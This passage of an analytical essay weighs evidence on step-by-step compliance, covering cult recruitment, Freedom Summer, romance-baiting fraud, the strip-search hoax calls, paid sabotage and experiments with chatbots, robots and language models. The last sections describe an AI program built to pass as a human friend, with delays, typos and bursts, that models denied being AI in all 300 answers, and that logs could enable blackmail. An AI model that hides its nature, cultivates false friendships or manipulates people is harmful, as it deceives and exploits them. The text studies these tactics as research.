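Without a trial, the next best evidence comes from comparing joiners with people who dropped out along the way. Guests who continued after the first workshop in Galanter's study felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who went home. The weekend may have won them over, or they may have arrived more sympathetic. The comparison at the end of the three weeks is more informative. People who joined had weaker personal ties outside the church than people who dropped out late, but the two groups held the church's beliefs equally strongly and felt equally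 attached to it.

If that is right, the workshops could have changed many guests' beliefs without changing their behavior. A late dropout may have gone home because someone was waiting there. But the comparison is between nine joiners and about 21 late dropouts, which is too few people to support much on its own.

The sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark, who observed an early American group of Moonies, found that the people who joined tended to have more ties to members than to outsiders. Stark remembered a man who was puzzled that such nice people could get worked up about "some guy in Korea", but who later came to share their enthusiasm. In his case, spending time with members apparently changed his mind about a doctrine he had at first rejected.

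*Networks and Religion* (2014) describes the same pattern among Mormons, who gain converts mainly through ordinary members' friendships rather than through missionaries. A published guide told members to avoid discussing religion while a friendship was forming and to mention their faith only later, much as Ruth's stranger does with her. Stark and William Bainbridge reported in 1980 that about one in 1,000 door-to-door calls by missionaries led to a conversion, compared with half of the meetings missionaries had with someone at a Mormon friend's home.

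Members presumably invite friends who have shown some interest, and friends who find the idea absurd decline. The 50% therefore applies to people who had already been screened for interest in ways the householders had not, so the gap doesn't mean that friendship makes people 500 times as likely to convert.

The London counts may also understate what more aggressive recruiters could do. Critics of the church regarded its camp at Boonville in northern California as far more systematic, and some English Moonies thought their American counterparts fanatical. Galanter wrote elsewhere that recruitment in the San Francisco Bay area was generally surreptitious, so guests often didn't know whose weekend they were attending. This deception resembles a low-ball, since the guest agrees to a pleasant weekend and learns the real terms afterwards. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, the anthropologist Galanti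 (1984) describes attending a three-day workshop in northern California under an assumed identity, expecting brainwashing. She found none, but was struck by how subtly and powerfully the members influenced her. There seems to be no count as good as Barker's for Boonville, so its reputation rests largely on the people who joined there.

### Going to Mississippi

In the summer of 1964, American civil rights organisations ran Freedom Summer, a project that brought student volunteers, most of them white and from the North, to Mississippi to register black voters and teach in summer schools. White supremacists murdered three of the campaign's workers, James Chaney, Andrew Goodman and Michael Schwerner. The project is useful for studying recruitment because its organisers kept the application forms, including those of people who never went.

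The sociologist Doug McAdam (1986), in *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism*, compared 720 applicants who went with 241 "no-shows" who withdrew. About three quarters therefore did what they had signed up for, whereas only about half of the students who promised to give blood in Foss and Dempsey's first experiment came. Evidently, people aren't always less likely to follow through when the act is more dangerous. However, the applicants had filled in a long form for a cause they cared about, while the students had said yes to a visitor at the door.

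McAdam distinguishes easy, safe activism, such as signing a petition, from demanding, risky activism, and describes the steps by which people move from one to the other. A person first comes to sympathise with a cause, often through family or friends. She then meets activists and takes part in something safe. She makes friends in the movement, learns its way of seeing things and begins to think of herself as an activist. These changes make a somewhat riskier action easier to accept, and the cycle can repeat many times. Strong belief makes her willing in principle, but her record of activism and her friends lead her to act on it.

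McAdam's data show three main differences between those who went and those who withdrew. His account predicts all three, but so does plain screening:

| Compared with no-shows, those who went had | If earlier steps changed them | If earlier steps only revealed who was keen |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of more organisations | Each group drew them further in | Keen people join more groups |
| More civil rights activity behind them | Each action made the next seem normal | Keen people had already acted |
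| More and closer ties to other participants | They made these friends in earlier actions | Keen people seek one another out |

The comparison is still much better than one between volunteers and the general public. Everyone in it had applied, and McAdam described both groups as committed supporters of the project, so screening by declared belief, the most obvious kind, can't explain much of the result. Less visible differences, such as courage or having parents who would not object, could still play a part.

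This objection probably weakens the link with friends least. Applicants who knew no other volunteer must have had some other strong reason to apply, perhaps unusual conviction, which should have made them more likely to go. They were less likely to go, so friends may have had more influence than the comparison suggests. But friends can have this influence without any earlier steps. A student who withdraws has to tell his roommate, who is still going, and the obedience experiments in which people could stop without a confrontation suggest how much having to face someone can matter.

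McAdam later traced the applicants. Both the volunteers and the no-shows had been very active before the summer, the volunteers more so. Afterwards the gap widened, and volunteers who kept in touch with one another were the most active of all. Many years later the volunteers were still more politically active than the no-shows. Kirkus Reviews quotes his conclusion that the summer "effectively resocialized and radicalized the volunteers".

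The widening gap between the two groups is the best evidence in the recruitment studies that an experience changed people. Screening alone can easily explain a steady gap, but not so easily one that grows. The gap could still have widened because some people were already becoming more radical in the spring of 1964 and would have continued without Mississippi. But a summer of shared danger seems to have changed the volunteers, and that is much more than a small request. The finding suggests that people who have done something drastic may go on to do more, but it doesn't show whether signing a petition could have led them to do something drastic in the first place.

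### Clicks and ribbons

McAdam's findings became widely known through *Small Change* (2010), a New Yorker article in which Malcolm Gladwell argued that risky activism depends on strong ties and that social media create only weak ones. Critics of online campaigns go further and claim that clicking, which they call slacktivism, replaces serious action. Projects21's *It's more than just a click* (2015), by contrast, reports that dedicated citizens see easy online acts as a useful tactic, and suggests that these acts may lead to lasting involvement.

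Screening alone would produce a correlation between online and offline activism, since people who care about a cause will support it in every way available. A 2020 review by Greijdanus and colleagues found that most studies link online activism with more activism offline, and that the evidence for slacktivism is mixed. In a 2013 study by Lee and Hsieh, people who signed an online petition were more likely to give to a related charity than people who declined to sign. Because people chose whether to sign, the difference does not show that signing had any effect.

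Experiments that randomly assign the first act have found less benefit from starting with a small request. In an experiment by Cornelissen, participants who could click a box to declare their support for UNICEF later thought up fewer slogans for the charity than participants who never saw the box. The two groups were equally likely to buy a chocolate bar it was selling. Schumann and Klein (2015) found in three experiments that an easy online act made people less willing to attend a discussion or join a demonstration, apparently because they felt they had already contributed.

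Kristofferson, White and Peloza (2014), in *The Nature of Slacktivism*, offer an explanation for the mixed results. They asked people for token support, the kind people give by wearing a ribbon or joining a Facebook group, and varied whether others could see it. People who gave it privately later did more for the cause than people who gave it publicly. They argue that public support satisfies the wish to look good, so people have nothing more to gain by helping further. Because private support doesn't impress anyone, people who give it consider whether they care about the cause and act accordingly.

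This seems to conflict with the view, reported by Isenberg and Brauer, that commitment is stronger when the first act is public. Both could be true if a public act ties people to a position, such as opposition to a new road, but also relieves them of any duty to do more about it. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. The difference matters a great deal to a requester who works in secret, because secrecy would remove a source of commitment on the view that Isenberg and Brauer report, but strengthen his first request on the other.

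The later tasks in these experiments were minor, in tier 1 or 2, and came soon after the token. Even if private tokens work as Kristofferson and colleagues think, they work by reminding people of a cause they already value. Ruth posted her parcel in private, but it served only the stranger's convenience, not a cause she valued.

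## Frauds, hoaxes and paid sabotage

Unlike church recruiters and civil rights organisers, fraudsters and hoax callers don't need people to come to share a belief. Some have led people they never met to hand over their savings, strip-search a colleague or set fire to a shop. These acts belong in tiers 3 to 5, and the requests often grew in stages. We should expect to find such cases if small steps can lead ordinary people to ruinous or criminal acts.

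We should also expect to find such cases if the steps only screened people. So in each case it matters what the person believed when they agreed and how many others refused the same request.

### Investing with a friend

In romance-baiting, a fraudster spends weeks becoming someone's close friend or romantic partner online, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. Criminal syndicates run much of this fraud from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders and 5 victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers and money launderers.

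The fraud starts with messages to many people. In the first few conversations, workers learn about a person's job, family and investing experience, and their team decides whether to continue. They drop people who have little money, seldom reply or keep raising doubts, and concentrate on those who seem lonely, eager and trusting. They then write to these people every day for weeks or months, posing as someone rich and attractive who brings up investing only gradually, as a mentor might.

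Once a victim trusts them, the workers must hand the conversation to a senior specialist, who introduces the fake investment platform. The first investments are small and appear to do well, and victims can often withdraw real money. The specialist then presses for larger sums. When the victim tries to withdraw those, the platform shows an error, freezes the account or requires a fee, and the scammers keep demanding money until the victim has nothing left or gives up.

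The evidence is better for the early stages than for the last. More than a hundred of the people interviewed had done the filtering and the daily messaging, but low-level workers did not run the final stage. The description of how the money changes hands therefore comes mainly from the senior insiders and five victims the researchers found through a Chinese support group.

Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, according to the FBI figures in Fox 29's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report*. Bashir (2026), in *FBI Data Reveals Who Scammers Targeted Most*, gives an average loss of $62,604 across all 181,565 complaints that involved cryptocurrency, and says that 18,589 of those people, about one in ten, lost more than $100,000. These totals include frauds in which nobody pretended to be a friend, and they leave out people who were too ashamed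 to complain or didn't know where to. They do show that tier 3 losses are common among people who complain.

### What the small wins do

Nobody outside the syndicates seems to know what share of the people they contact end up paying, and it could be tiny. If one person in 10,000 paid the average loss in the FBI's figures, a syndicate would take in about $6.26 per person contacted. A first message costs almost nothing, and workers soon drop anyone who looks unpromising. Syndicates could therefore profit with a success rate far too low for any experiment on request sequences to detect.

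Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the roughly 300 staff in one division in Myanmar worked on first contact and trust-building, leaving about 40 to exploit the victims. Syndicates presumably assign so many people to preparation because it brings in more than asking strangers for money outright. But the 87% covers both finding suitable people and winning them over, so it doesn't show how much of the labour goes to each. The labour is also cheap, because much of it is forced.

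The gradual steps probably do help, though not in the way self-perception theory suggests. A victim who sends $500 and gets $600 back learns that the platform pays out. A cautious person might run exactly this test before investing more, and the fraudsters arrange for the platform to pass it. The first call in Freedman and Fraser's soap survey may have worked the same way.

Deception also changes what the victim is agreeing to. She loses her savings, a tier 3 sacrifice, but she believed she was making a profitable investment offered by a friend with a good record. If he had asked her outright to give him $60,000, she would very likely have refused, however many small favours she had already done him.

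As in the dollar auction, a victim can keep paying the fees at the end without making any error about sunk costs, even though the payments look like a clear example of escalating commitment. Suppose her account shows $80,000 and the platform demands $8,000 to release it. Paying is worthwhile if she thinks there is more than a 10% chance of getting the money. If the platform then demands another $8,000, the threshold is still 10%, whatever she has already paid. Her mistake is believing that the balance is real, and she should believe it less after the first broken promise. Her reluctance to accept a loss may well make that harder, but the fraud could work on someone without that reluctance.

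Some evidence suggests that false belief matters more than the pull of earlier payments. Under Operation Level Up, the FBI contacts people while they are being defrauded. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the operation has warned more than 8,000 people and reduced losses by over $500 million, roughly $60,000 each. If earlier payments kept victims in the scheme whatever they believed, a warning would save them little. The savings are hard to verify because they depend on an estimate of what people would have lost without the warning, but even a much smaller saving would mean that many victims stop when someone credible tells them the truth.

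The workers in the compounds commit crimes too, and the syndicates use force on them. Insiders described threats of violence for missed quotas and inflated charges that put workers in debt; one had received a bill for "breathing seaside air". Some had come because of a false job offer, which resembles a low-ball, but the threats and debt kept them there. Although these organisations know a great deal about leading people on gradually, they rely on locked compounds to get hundreds of workers to defraud strangers every day.

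Language models have made some of this work easier. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish their style and draft replies. None described a friendship that a machine conducted from start to finish, and they said that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models. Senior staff kept the final stage for themselves. (The same paper includes a week-long experiment in which a machine did the befriending, which belongs with the other studies of machine requesters.)

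### A policeman on the telephone

The hoax calls took hours, while romance-baiting takes months. From 1994 to 2004, somebody posing as a police officer called fast-food restaurants and other businesses in the United States, said that an employee had stolen something and talked managers into searching her. Acree (2009) writes in the Kentucky Court of Appeals judgment on the best-documented case, *McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn*, that the hoax succeeded more than thirty times at McDonald's restaurants alone. Some of the calls ended in sexual assault.

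That case happened in Mount Washington, Kentucky, in April 2004. The caller told an assistant manager that an 18-year-old employee had stolen a purse, and that the employee could either be searched in the office or go to the police station. Once the assistant manager had taken the employee's clothes and belongings, the caller wanted other people to guard her and follow his instructions, and he spoke to three of them in turn.

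| Person | Joined | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant manager | At the start | Searched the employee and kept her in the office for more than three hours |
| Cook | After the search | Refused, said the situation was unacceptable and went back to work |
| Assistant manager's fiancé | After the search | Followed increasingly abusive instructions for nearly two hours, ending in sexual assault |
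| Maintenance worker | After the fiancé left | Refused, and with other staff recognised the call as a hoax |

The assistant manager is the best example here of someone who went along step by step. She began by answering questions about a theft and ended by leaving a naked teenager alone with a man, although she didn't learn until later that he had assaulted the girl. Of the other three people, who had taken none of the early steps, two refused and one went further than she had. Four people are too few to show that her earlier steps mattered, but the pattern fits that explanation.

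The case also shows how a requester can replace people who refuse. When the cook refused, the caller told the assistant manager to bring somebody else. If the fiancé had also refused, the caller could have asked for a third person. Acree records that the cook took no further action after leaving the office, so his refusal protected him but not the employee.

Authority was plainly important. The expert witnesses attributed the events to an instinct to obey perceived authority, and the caller combined a policeman's supposed power with a manager's real power over her staff. Fear also played a part. When a caller tricked staff at an Applebee's near Salt Lake City in 2003, he threatened to arrest them if they didn't search a waitress, according to Deseret News' *Restaurant falls for strip search prank* (2003). The employee in Kentucky protested throughout, and the court upheld the jury's finding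 of false imprisonment.

Few of Milgram's participants obeyed to the end when the orders came by telephone, yet the hoax caller also gave his orders only by telephone and sometimes got extreme obedience. These results can be compatible, because he could keep calling restaurants until he reached someone who would obey.

The assistant manager stopped as soon as she found out that the caller was lying. He had claimed to have the store manager on another line, but when the assistant manager finally rang her, the store manager said she had been asleep, according to ABC News' *Strip-Search Case Closed?* (2006). After three hours of increasingly serious steps, the assistant manager neither defended what she was doing nor carried on, which suggests that she had complied because she believed the caller was a policeman. The court similarly accepted evidence that training or a warning would have prevented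 the hoaxes from succeeding again. A warning would hardly have helped if people had obeyed out of commitment to their earlier acts.

Belief that the caller was a policeman explains the fiancé's conduct less well, because no real officer would order a sexual assault. The gradual steps are more plausible as a cause here, since each instruction was only somewhat worse than the one before. He testified that the caller "had control of his mind", but he had pleaded guilty and agreed to testify for the prosecution, so he had reasons to present himself as a victim. He may also have been willing to do these things once someone who seemed to have authority permitted them. The cook came in at the same stage and refused, so the situation alone did not compel anyone.

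### Seventy successes out of how many calls?

The usual figure for the whole series is 70. CBS News' *Strip-Search Hoaxer* quotes a private investigator who had used lawsuits, newspapers and police reports to document about 70 calls by 2004. Years later, the Louisville television station WHAS11 reported that detectives put the number of completed searches at 70 or more. Lawsuits and newspapers mostly cover calls that worked, so the two figures probably describe much the same incidents. Neither includes calls where the manager hung up, and embarrassed companies probably kept some successful calls quiet.

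Police charged one man, a Florida prison guard, in the Kentucky case, and a jury acquitted him in 2006. ABC News reported that no restaurant had received such a call since his arrest, which suggests that one person, whoever he was, made most of the calls. If so, the table shows how many calls he would have needed to succeed 70 times in ten years.

| Share of calls that worked | Calls needed for 70 successes | Calls a week |
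|---|---|---|
| 50% | 140 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 350 | 0.7 |
| 5% | 1,400 | 3 |
| 1% | 7,000 | 13 |

One man with a telephone card could have made any of these numbers of calls. In the top row of the table, half of all managers would search an employee on a stranger's word, and in the bottom row hardly any would. The seventy known cases are consistent with either rate.

The only count of these calls that includes refusals covers three restaurants. After the Utah incident, sheriff's deputies found that the same man had called two other Applebee's restaurants nearby, where staff dismissed his demands. One success in three is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 90%. A deputy told Deseret News that people fall for the call "more often than not", but she would have heard mostly about the calls that worked.

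The Maine newspaper Sun Journal reported that the caller persuaded managers at four Wendy's restaurants in Massachusetts to search employees in February 2004. This seems to suggest a higher success rate than in Utah, but nobody seems to have reported how many other restaurants in the area he tried, so the two sets of figures can't be combined to conclude that five calls out of seven worked. Detectives traced the calling cards, and someone could have settled the question by ringing every number in the cards' records and asking what happened. No list of those calls appears to be public.

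### Paid by the task

The sabotage cases also involve payment. Prosecutors in several European countries say that Russian intelligence services have used messaging apps, mainly Telegram, to hire local people for jobs ranging from putting up posters to arson. Russia denies this.

One of the clearest graded series of tasks comes from Poland, where a court in Lublin convicted fourteen people in December 2023. Members of the group had distributed propaganda leaflets, installed cameras along railway lines that carried aid to Ukraine and prepared to derail a train. The tasks range from tier 1 or 2 to the edge of tier 5, and in sequence they look much like the gradual slide that the strong version describes.

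Each job also screened the recruits. After several jobs, the recruiter would know who takes orders, keeps quiet and asks few questions, and therefore whom to ask about the train, whether or not the leaflet work had changed anyone.

Other recruits seem to have started with a serious crime. A 17-year-old Ukrainian set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius in May 2024. Lithuanian prosecutors said that he and another young man had been offered €10,000 and a BMW, and the reward was apparently the main attraction. In 2025 a court sentenced him to three years and four months in prison. In London, men set fire to a warehouse holding goods for Ukraine in March 2024. The ringleader, who was in touch over Telegram with an account linked to the Russian mercenary group Wagner, was already a drug dealer. He was sentenced to 17 years.

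The London group's plans did grow after the fire. They discussed burning a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair and kidnapping the owner. The first arson may have made further crimes easier for them, or the people giving the orders may have offered bigger jobs to men who had proved willing. In either case, the sequence began with a serious crime rather than a small favour.

Deception can make even small steps dangerous. In March 2025 a bomb exploded in the Ukrainian city of Ivano-Frankivsk while two teenagers were carrying it, killing a 17-year-old and badly injuring a 15-year-old. Ukraine's security service said their Russian handlers had set it off remotely. If that is right, the boys had agreed to deliver a device, and the handlers had planned for them to die with it. Taking such a job is no evidence that someone is willing to die, just as a victim of romance-baiting never agrees to lose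 her savings.

Ruth could also be led to do serious harm without a gradual approach. If someone claiming to be from the licensing authority rang to say the check had gone through, she might release the order on the first day, believing she was following the rule. The stranger would not need months of birdwatching chat to trick her this way, though the chat might tell him which official's name to use.

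### Refusals that nobody records

Courts had no reason to count the people who ignored the offers on Telegram. Someone who put up posters for money and then refused to burn anything is unlikely to appear in an arson trial, and someone who deleted the first message won't appear at all. Reconstructing the process from convictions therefore makes it look as if everyone who started also finished. Barker could avoid this mistake only because she had a list of every workshop guest.

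Counting only successes also makes the method recruiters use most look like the most effective one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that recruiters approach 900 people through a series of small tasks and ask another 100 outright to set a fire. If 1% of the first group and 2% of the second agree, nine arsonists will have started with small tasks and two will have been asked directly. If police catch all eleven, more than four fifths of the cases on file will involve gradual escalation, even though asking outright had twice the success rate. The reverse could also happen, so a set of cases dominated by direct requests would not prove that small steps are useless.

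The missing dropout figures probably exist in the offenders' own records. Syndicates that run romance-baiting scams track their workers' targets and quotas, and a sabotage recruiter's Telegram account contains the conversations that led nowhere as well as those that led to a fire. Police who seize such records could count how many people received a first message, how many accepted each task and when the rest stopped replying. Even one complete set would give a dropout rate for each stage.

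## When a machine makes the requests

Experiments in which a web page, a robot or a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) makes the requests can count the refusals that court files on paid sabotage leave out, because software logs every conversation. Only a few of them follow Freedman and Fraser in comparing a large request made after a small one with the same request made directly. More of them compare a machine with a person who asks for the same thing. These comparisons measure how well the machine gets people to agree, but not whether small steps lead to large ones, because a machine may do better than a person without any help from earlier favours.

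### A petition, a star rating and a questionnaire

The simplest machine requester is a web page. In *Fund-Raising on the Web*, Gueguen and Jacob (2001) invited 1,008 people from e-mail lists to visit a site that supported a humanitarian organisation. Some visitors saw a petition before a page asking for a donation, while the others saw the donation request straight away. People complied with the donation request more often when the petition came first.

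The same organisation made the second request immediately, the arrangement that worked worst in Chartrand and colleagues' experiment with human requesters. A web page may avoid that problem because hardly anybody feels that it owes them a favour. If few visitors gave, the measured effect must have been large to reach statistical significance. With about 500 people in each group, if 2% gave when asked directly (an invented rate), the petition would have had to more than double that rate. The experiment may therefore have overestimated the effect, as the early household experiments probably did.

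Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2020), in *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance*, had German volunteers ask a bank's chatbot whether their debit card would work in the United States. After answering, the chatbot asked whether they would fill in a questionnaire that took five to seven minutes. It first asked some people for a rating of one to five stars, then made the larger request as soon as they gave it. The experimenters also varied the chatbot's manner. The friendly version called itself "Alex" and "I", asked "How are you?" and responded to the mood of the answer.

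| Agreed to the questionnaire | Asked outright | Asked for a star rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 63% | 77% |
| Friendly chatbot | 84% | 95% |

Adam and colleagues write that people who gave the rating were more than twice as likely to agree, but that figure is an odds ratio, 2.5 after adjustment for age, gender and other traits. The ratio of agreement rates is 1.22 for the plain chatbot and 1.13 for the friendly one. Both are below the 1.47 of Burger's pooled experiments, though they had little room to be higher, since most people agreed without any preparation.

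The bigger problem is that the table leaves out the 22 people who refused the small request, which was to give a rating. The researchers removed them because an early refusal can lower later compliance, as it did in Snyder and Cunningham's telephone survey. But that effect is one of the drawbacks of starting small, and without the refusers, the table compares people screened for willingness to comply with people who were not screened.

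A rough calculation shows that leaving out the people who refused the small request could have hidden a loss. After the other exclusions, 179 people remained. Suppose that the chatbot asked half of them, about 90, for a star rating first, so that 22 refused and 68 went on. About 86% of those 68, or 58 people, agreed to the questionnaire. If none of the 22 would have agreed, the rate for the whole group was 64%, compared with about 73% of the people whom the chatbot asked outright, and the bank would have lost some questionnaires by asking for the rating first. To match the 73%, about 8 of the 22 would have had to agree, and in the 1966 soap experiment none of roughly two dozen refusers did. The chatbot experiment therefore doesn't establish that the small request gained anything.

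The friendly manner raised agreement by more, 21 points when the chatbot asked outright. This comparison is also weak, because the researchers dropped 97 of the 308 people who started the study after they failed a question about what the chatbot had done. Friendliness appeared to work by giving people a sense of dealing with somebody, which Adam and colleagues call social presence, but it did not make the star rating more effective. They conclude that foot-in-the-door depends on people's wish to be consistent rather than on how human the requester seems, although a study with under forty people in each group could easily miss an interaction between friendliness and the star rating.

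The conversation ended whichever answer people gave, so the experiment measured verbal compliance with a tier 1 request. Participants knew throughout that they were talking to software. *(Un-)persuasive robots* (Boos, Schauer and colleagues, 2024) tested the same combination of human-like cues and foot-in-the-door with robots in three experiments. The "(Un-)" in its title suggests that the combination did not transfer smoothly.

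### A robot in the experimenter's place

A robot has a body, so it can stand in for the experimenter, whose presence mattered so much in the obedience experiments. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) used the shortened Polish procedure, with ten switches up to 150 volts. A professor instructed 20 people and a humanoid robot instructed another 20. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 18 people in each group pressed all ten switches. The other two in the professor's group stopped at the seventh and ninth switches, and the other two in the robot's group both stopped at the eighth.

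Equal results in groups of 20 do not establish that a robot has as much authority as a professor, because the true difference could still be about 20 percentage points in either direction. In another experiment at the same university, *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, 63% of people obeyed a humanoid robot that supervised a dull task, compared with 75% under a human supervisor. Those who worked for the robot were also slower and less effective. An experiment needs about 230 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, so the shock experiment would almost certainly have missed it.

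Konrad Maj, who worked on both experiments, told SWPS University that people may lose motivation when a machine supervises them. That would matter more for a series of favours spread over months than for pressing ten switches in one sitting. The shocks take a few minutes and the session keeps people going, while dull work gives them time to question why they are doing it for a robot.

The robot with the shock generator also had borrowed authority, because participants had come to a university laboratory and the robot followed a script that psychologists had written. If obedience depends on feeling that somebody else is responsible, as Milgram thought, people should be less willing to obey a robot alone, because nobody can hold a robot to account. Participants may have seen the university as responsible instead. An experiment could test this by having the robot give the same orders somewhere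 with no institution in sight, though an ethics committee probably wouldn't allow those orders.

Maj also told Science in Poland that people obey even when a robot escalates its demands. Participants did obey the robot, but it didn't ask any group for 150 volts straight away. When the same laboratory made that comparison with a human experimenter, leaving out the earlier switches made no significant difference to obedience. The robot's escalation may likewise have had no effect.

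People will sometimes take a risk for a robot without any escalation. Science in Poland mentions research on evacuating a burning building in which most people followed a robot's directions towards a dark room with no visible exit. They presumably complied because they mistakenly believed it knew the way, just as the restaurant managers complied because they thought they were talking to a policeman.

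### A week with an invented friend

The robots and the bank's chatbot followed scripts, but a language model can hold an open conversation for days, which is closer to what Ruth's stranger does. Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed the fraud workers, also tested whether a model could replace the workers in the trust-building stage.

Thirty-two people, mostly from a university community, joined what they believed was a study of how people form relationships online, and 22 finished it. For seven days they exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training. The participants didn't know that the other was a program built on two language models. Both partners worked from an agenda based on fraudsters' handbooks, but kept the conversations platonic.

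A model by itself would soon have given itself away, because it answers instantly in long, tidy paragraphs and never writes first. The researchers surrounded it with other software to correct this:

- Each morning the program wrote a new set of instructions, containing its invented life story, the day's agenda, a summary of every earlier day and the last 20 messages.
- It broke replies into short bursts, added small typing errors and waited a few minutes before answering.
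- When a participant fell silent, another model judged whether they had said goodnight or might welcome a message, and the program wrote again only in the second case.
- It went offline overnight.

On the seventh day each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app on their phone. The program succeeded with 46% of people and the human partners with 18%. Participants also reported more emotional trust in the program than in the human partners, and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One participant said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." When the program forgot somebody's name, they accepted its apology for being forgetful.

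With 22 people, the percentages correspond to about 10 installations for the program and 4 for the human partners. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 68% for the program and from 5% to 40% for the human partners. Everyone dealt with both partners, so the proper test counts only people who installed one app and not the other. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the program, six people installed only the program's app and nobody installed only the human's. A split that uneven would occur by chance about three times in a hundred. If one of the four had refused the program, the split would be seven to one, which would occur by chance about seven times in a hundred. By the usual standard, then, the program's compliance rate is significantly higher, as Gressel and colleagues report, only if everyone who complied with the human also complied with the program.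 The evidence for a difference in overall trust is stronger (p = 0.007).

The partners also recommended different apps, each with its own pretext. The human partners suggested a puzzle app and the program a productivity app, and some people who would try a productivity app have no interest in puzzles. Swapping the apps for half of the participants would have removed this difference. The human partners were also beginners doing the job as part of their ordinary work, whereas workers in the fraud compounds have months of practice.

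The main gap in the evidence for the step-by-step claim is that no group heard the request on the first day. Participants heard a single request after a week of friendly attention, and some might have installed an app for any partner in a university study. The week of conversation added 16 points if 30% would have installed it on day one, but nothing if 46% would have. An experiment that randomly assigned people to hear the request on day one or day seven would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 46%. A third group that received small requests during the week would separate the effect of increasing requests from the effect of friendly conversation.

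The participants had also agreed to chat every day, so the study skipped the point at which most strangers stop replying. Suppose that 1% of strangers messaged by the program were still chatting a week later. At its success rate in the experiment, about 4.6 in every 1,000 people contacted would install the app. A human partner who kept 3% of strangers talking but persuaded only 18% of those would get 5.4 in 1,000. Which requester does better in practice could therefore depend mostly on how many strangers keep replying, which the study did not measure.

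### Ten minutes and a pound

In a much larger comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI system raised more for Save the Children than professional canvassers did. After a conversation, 2,888 people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give away. Those who talked to the AI gave an average of 21.3 pence more than people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI increased both the size of the gifts and the number of people who gave, with a lead of six donors in every hundred people.

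Each participant had one conversation, not a sequence of requests, with a median length of ten minutes and five exchanges. The money they could donate came from the researchers. Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all 14 questions about how it had tried to persuade them, including two about "commitment escalation". Those two ratings might suggest that the AI led people on through small agreements, but the researchers think participants may have felt more convinced and so rated it higher on everything. The researchers had instructed the model to explain what a donation would achieve, not to work up from small agreements.

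In September 2026, about four and a half months after the experiment, the researchers gave the same people another £1 and asked again. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this second donation.

The follow-up is too weak a test of foot-in-the-door to count against the technique. The AI group contained more people who had already given once, but only six more in every hundred. Even if having given before raised a person's second gift by 20 pence, those extra donors would have raised the group's average by just over a penny. The researchers estimated a difference of 1.4 pence between the AI and canvasser groups, and the data are compatible with anything from 2.2 pence less to 5 pence more.

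In the three experiments on political opinions, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points straight after one persuasive conversation to 1.9 points at a follow-up, usually about ten months later. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. So one conversation is not enough for a machine to keep most of its influence. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. For the step-by-step claim, that is the most important question to test next.

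### Why the model won, and what posing as a person costs

The experiments on political opinions also suggest that the AI's advantage came from writing more, and faster, than human debaters could. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while expert debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Across the experimental conditions, the number of claims closely predicted how far people's opinions moved, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 50 words at a debater's pace, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

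To pass as a person, a program that pretends to be Ruth's friend has to write short messages and take its time, as Gressel and colleagues' program did, so it loses the advantage that beat the debaters. A program under those limits still equalled the debaters, which is better than most fraudsters can do. But Gressel and colleagues' program can't have beaten its human rivals by being faster. Gressel and colleagues think it won by being attentive and cheerful, and one participant called it a very good listener.

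The same result limits what a large amount of information could do at tier 4. Many people have never thought hard about a policy question or about what a donation to Save the Children achieves, so new claims can change their views. Ruth, by contrast, already knows that the order needs a licence check. Thirty-seven claims about the customer might persuade her that the check had gone through. That is a danger because people in these experiments were poor at noticing false claims, but it does not depend on earlier favours.

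It is easy to hide that the requester is a machine. Gressel and colleagues gave three commercial models the same instructions as their invented friend and asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times. The models did not admit to being an AI in any of the 300 answers. People who know they are talking to a machine may still comply, as the bank chatbot's users did. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive.

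### Patience, memory, many names and reach

The experiments with people identified conditions under which requests succeed. The table shows which of these conditions a program that communicates only by text could meet. The right-hand column is inferred from how such a program works, not from tests.

| Condition that helped human requesters | Can a text-only program meet it? |
|---|---|
| Some days between two requests from the same person | Yes, at almost no cost |
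| A different person making the second request | Yes, by using another account |
| The same person announcing the higher cost (low-ball) | Yes, but not while switching accounts |
| Friends who are also taking part | Only by inventing them |
| An authority in the room | No |
| Having to refuse somebody face to face | No |

The ability to wait is probably the least of these advantages. A recruiter has to keep track of the people he plans to ask again, while a program can schedule thousands of second requests in advance. But the opinion experiments suggest that influence fades over months, so a program would need regular contact rather than long gaps between requests, and it would need people who keep answering.

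Memory serves the same purpose, since a friend who remembers the name of Ruth's cat seems to care. Gressel and colleagues' program kept only the latest messages and summaries of earlier days, which is presumably why it forgot a participant's name and introduced itself twice. More capable models may make fewer such mistakes. A record of every favour also makes it easy to remind someone what she has done, which helps to keep her committed and, once she has broken a rule, to blackmail her.

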